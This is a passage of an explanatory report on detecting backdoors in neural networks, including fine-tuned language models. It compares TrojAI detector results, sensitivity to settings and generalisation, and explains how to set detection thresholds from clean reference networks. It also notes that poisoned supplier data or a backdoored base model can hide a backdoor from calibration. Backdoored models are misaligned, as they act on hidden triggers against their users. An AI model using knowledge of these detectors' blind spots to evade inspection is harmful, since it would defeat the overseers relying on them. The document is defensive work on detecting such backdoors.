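Each detector in TrojAI output a probability p that a model had a backdoor. The cross-entropy for one model is −ln p if it has a backdoor and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, and a detector's result is the average over all models. Lower is better, and a detector that always answers 50 per cent gets 0.69. The table shows some of the trigger-inversion results that Reese and colleagues list.

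| Round | Team | ROC-AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, August 2020 | Indiana University | 0.71 | 6.19 |
| Images, December 2020 | Indiana University | 0.65 | 1.54 |
| Images, February 2021 | Indiana University | 0.61 | 1.35 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | SRI | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Language models, April 2024 | Purdue | 1.00 | 0.32 |

Indiana's August 2020 entry ranked models clearly better than chance, but its cross-entropy was nine times that of guessing. If all its answers were close to 0 or 1 and half of the models had backdoors, a ROC-AUC of 0.71 means that 29 per cent of the answers were wrong. Each wrong answer must then have added about 21 to the total, which corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of one in two billion.

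If the detector had output 71 per cent instead of almost 100, and 29 per cent instead of almost 0, its cross-entropy would have been 0.60, but its ranking and yes-or-no verdicts would have been the same. So a very high cross-entropy doesn't prove that a threshold of 50 per cent was wrong, though it does mean that an inspector could not have trusted the detector's probabilities.

Indiana's cross-entropy improved greatly over the next two rounds while its ranking got worse. SRI's network-traffic entry had the same ROC-AUC as Indiana's first entry but about a tenth of the cross-entropy. The two metrics evidently measure different abilities, and a team can improve one without the other. In the September 2022 image round, for example, one team cut its cross-entropy from 0.35 to 0.26 over 14 submissions, while its ROC-AUC rose only from 0.959 to 0.966.

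In a more extreme example, from the PDF round of December 2022, one team restricted a detector's answers to 0 and 0.92 and achieved the round's lowest cross-entropy, 0.147, with a ROC-AUC of 0.958. These figures fit a detector that caught every backdoor and flagged about 8 per cent of clean models. Another entry from the same team ranked models better, with a ROC-AUC of 0.992, but had a cross-entropy of 0.244. An inspector could benefit from the better ranking only by finding a good threshold.

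### Older detectors on newer models

TrojAI's evaluators tested whether detectors were too specialised by running the entries from each of three image rounds on models from the other two. The table gives the results of two teams. The last column covers all of a team's entries, and the other figures are for the team's listed trigger-inversion entry in its own round.

| Entries designed for | Team | ROC-AUC in own round | Cross-entropy in own round | Performance on the other two rounds |
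|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Purdue | 0.91 | 0.34 | slight success on December, poor on February |
| August 2020 | SRI | 0.88 | 0.47 | slight success on both |
| December 2020 | Purdue | 0.92 | 0.32 | several good on August, none good on February |
| December 2020 | SRI | 0.91 | 0.37 | limited on both |
| February 2021 | Purdue | 0.90 | 0.32 | some good on August and fair on December |
| February 2021 | SRI | 0.93 | 0.34 | poor on both |

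Reese and colleagues regard the Purdue team's results as a success for the programme because the team's entries worked on more rounds over time. However, TrojAI had already released training models from the two earlier rounds by February 2021, so the team had seen similar models before. Running an older detector on a later round is a better test of how well it works on unfamiliar models. The August entries had little success on later models, and none of Purdue's December entries did well on the February ones.

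SRI had the best ROC-AUC in the February round but did poorly on the earlier models. A detector can therefore rank one family of models well and do poorly on another, even when both families recognise invented traffic signs.

The evaluators measured these failures by cross-entropy, which doesn't show whether a detector lost its ability to rank models or ranked them just as well with all its scores shifted up or down. A new threshold would fix only the second problem. Reporting the ROC-AUC for each combination of rounds would have helped to distinguish the two.

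The evaluators also looked for overfitting, in which a detector learns the peculiarities of its reference models instead of general signs of a backdoor. They compared each entry's results on the public training models with its results on two hidden sets. Teams saw their scores on one hidden set after each submission, and the evaluators held back the other as a further check.

In the February 2021 round, the Purdue team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the training models and poorly on both hidden sets. The fifth did worse on the training models but much better on the hidden ones, and it was the first to reach the round's goal. SRI's last submission showed a similar trade-off. An inspector who sets a threshold using the models used to develop the detector will therefore tend to overestimate how well the detector works.

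Teams could submit a new version roughly every 12 hours, so they might also have tuned their detectors to the hidden set used for scoring. The evaluators found no sign of this, since the detectors did not do much better on that set than on the one the evaluators had kept back.

### The detector's own settings

Changing a detector's settings can also move its scores across a fixed threshold. Reese and colleagues tested this on two leading entries, one from ICSI and one from the team involving Purdue. They varied one setting at a time, trying 128 values within the developers' recommended range. For each value, they retrained the detector and ran it on 119 models, which gave 15,232 verdicts per setting. A verdict was wrong if the detector put the probability of a backdoor above 50 per cent for a clean model or below 50 per cent for a backdoored one.

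Neither entry is clearly a trigger-inversion detector. ICSI's method analyses weights, and the other entry's setting names suggest a gradient-based classifier. Both use gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. The "learning rate" in the table controls how much each new tree changes the result and is unrelated to the suspect network's training.

| Detector | Setting varied | Wrong verdicts | Average number of models misjudged, out of 119 |
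|---|---|---|---|
| ICSI | minimum examples per branch end | 158 | 1.2 |
| ICSI | learning rate | 1,559 | 12.2 |
| ICSI | features available to the trees | 3,135 | 24.5 |
| Purdue team | amount of added noise | 1,024 | 8.0 |
| Purdue team | depth of the trees | 1,139 | 8.9 |
| Purdue team | learning rate | 1,382 | 10.8 |

ICSI's detector misjudged about one model on average when the evaluators varied the minimum number of examples, but more than 24 when they varied the number of features. In the second case, it raised false alarms on 27 per cent of clean models and missed 14 per cent of backdoors. The evaluators tried only values within the recommended range, so following the developers' advice could easily have produced a much worse detector.

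The Purdue team's detector was less sensitive. It made 1,024 errors across the 128 values of the added-noise setting, exactly eight per value, which suggests that the setting made no difference and that the detector misjudged the same eight models every time.

These models were probably malware classifiers, although Reese and colleagues say they were object-detection models. The attack names and the ROC-AUC and cross-entropy of the Purdue team's entry match those in the PDF round. The results don't show whether a bad setting spoiled the ranking or only shifted the scores.

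Trigger-inversion detectors have comparable settings. For example, the width of ODSCAN's search area strongly affected its detection rate, and TopoTrigger's final classifier could be as sensitive as the two entries in the table.

In a smaller experiment on another PDF detector, changing the settings shifted the scores more for models that the detector misjudged. If this also holds for trigger inversion, an inspector could run the detector with several reasonable settings and distrust any verdict that keeps changing. The inspector would not need to know whether the model has a backdoor.

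### A change of learning rate

A threshold can also fail because the suspect model was trained differently from the reference models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a detector that examines only the weights of fine-tuned language models, without running them. It doesn't search for an input, so it is not trigger inversion, but it needs a threshold chosen in much the same way.

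For each token in the vocabulary, the detector measures how much fine-tuning changed the early layers' response to that token. It then compares the result with the same measurement from several clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model. The threshold is the highest score among clean models not used in that comparison.

Two of the six clean models tested were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. They scored 5 and 6 per cent above the threshold, so the detector would have wrongly flagged them. Khilar then rescaled each model's weight changes to a size typical of clean models. This removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in the test.

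That correction is useful, but it addresses only one known difference between training recipes. The detector's margin also depended on the base model. The lowest score among backdoored models was 2.2 times the threshold for SmolLM2, the model used in development, but only 1.3 times the threshold for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The Qwen threshold came from a single clean model, so another clean model trained the same way would have about an even chance of scoring above it.

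### Setting the threshold from clean networks

An inspector who knows how the suspect network was trained can calibrate the detector by training several clean networks with the same architecture, data and recipe, but different random starting weights. The inspector runs the detector on each clean network, with the same settings planned for the suspect, and uses the highest score as the threshold. In the example with two architectures, this gives a threshold of 1.4 for A and 2.9 for B, and the detector then classifies all 16 networks correctly.

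The inspector has to calibrate the threshold separately for each kind of network. If the inspector pooled the clean networks from A and B, the threshold would be 2.9 and the detector would miss every backdoor in A. With nine combinations of architecture and dataset, the inspector would need nine sets of clean networks.

The number of networks in each set depends on how strong a guarantee the inspector wants. If the suspect is clean and comes from the same process as n reference networks, it is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. The chance that it has the highest one, and so causes a false alarm, is

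1 / (n + 1)

For a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, n has to be 19. But that chance is an average over all the sets of reference networks the inspector might have trained. If the scores in the inspector's set all happen to be low, the threshold will be too low, and the inspector will get too many false alarms among all later suspects of that kind.

To guard against such bad luck, consider the score that only 5 per cent of clean networks exceed. The threshold allows too many false alarms only if all n reference networks fall below that score, which has a probability of

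0.95ⁿ

With 19 networks, this probability is 38 per cent. It drops below 5 per cent at 59 networks. The inspector can then be 95 per cent confident that the true false-alarm rate is no higher than 5 per cent.

The table gives the cost of several options, at the five to ten GPU hours per network that TrojAI's simpler models took.

| False-alarm rate | Threshold | Clean networks needed | GPU hours for training |
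|---|---|---|---|
| 5% on average | highest score | 19 | 95–190 |
| at most 5%, with 95% confidence | highest score | 59 | 295–590 |
| at most 5%, with 95% confidence | second-highest score | 93 | 465–930 |
| at most 1%, with 95% confidence | highest score | 299 | 1,495–2,990 |

Setting the threshold at the second-highest score takes more networks, but it keeps a single clean network with an unusually high score from raising the threshold so far that the detector misses most backdoors. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU hour, training 59 networks would cost between $590 and $1,180. Eight GPUs could train them in about two to three days.

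Running the detector takes time on top of the training. At the speeds reported for TrojAI models, K-Arm would finish 59 scans in at most six hours, but Neural Cleanse could take as long as the training.

Fewer clean networks would be enough if their scores followed a known distribution. If the scores were normally distributed, ten networks would give the same guarantee as 59, provided the inspector set the threshold 2.91 standard deviations above the mean score. But there is little reason to expect the anomaly index to be normally distributed, because it divides by a spread that can be very small in some networks.

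By the same arithmetic, the published tests establish little about false-alarm rates. Wang and colleagues found no false alarms on five clean networks, which at 95 per cent confidence rules out only rates above 45 per cent. For the six clean models in Khilar's corrected test, the limit is 39 per cent. In some later TrojAI rounds, teams received just one clean model and one backdoored one to calibrate their detectors, far too few for this method to give a useful guarantee.

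Setting the threshold with clean reference networks limits false alarms but not misses. To estimate how many backdoors the threshold would miss, the inspector would also have to train backdoored networks. That requires guessing the attacker's trigger and poisoning rate, and a bad guess could make the estimate badly wrong.

### When calibration is impossible

Calibration requires the training data, which an inspector often can't get. A public dataset with similar images may be a reasonable substitute, but the guarantee then no longer holds. If the supplier provides the data, it may contain the poisoned examples. The reference networks would then have the same backdoor as the suspect model, so the suspect model's high score would look normal.

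An unknown training recipe is less of a problem, because the inspector can train the reference networks with a range of learning rates and training lengths so that the threshold allows for this variation. This usually raises the threshold and causes the detector to miss more backdoors. The guarantee also applies only on average over the recipes in the set, so clean networks trained with an unusual recipe could still cause many false alarms.

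Large language models are too expensive to train from scratch 59 times. Reference models are easier to produce for a fine-tuned model, because the inspector can start from the same base model and repeat only the fine-tuning. This assumes that the base model is clean, since a backdoor in it may carry over to all the reference models.

Calibrating a threshold makes little sense for a single image classifier, because anyone with the data, recipe and computing power to train 59 clean networks could use one of them instead of the suspect network. Calibration is more practical for a public repository checking hundreds of networks of the same kind, or for a testing organisation that publishes thresholds for common combinations of architecture and dataset. An inspector could use a published threshold without training any networks, provided that the suspect network matches one of those combinations.
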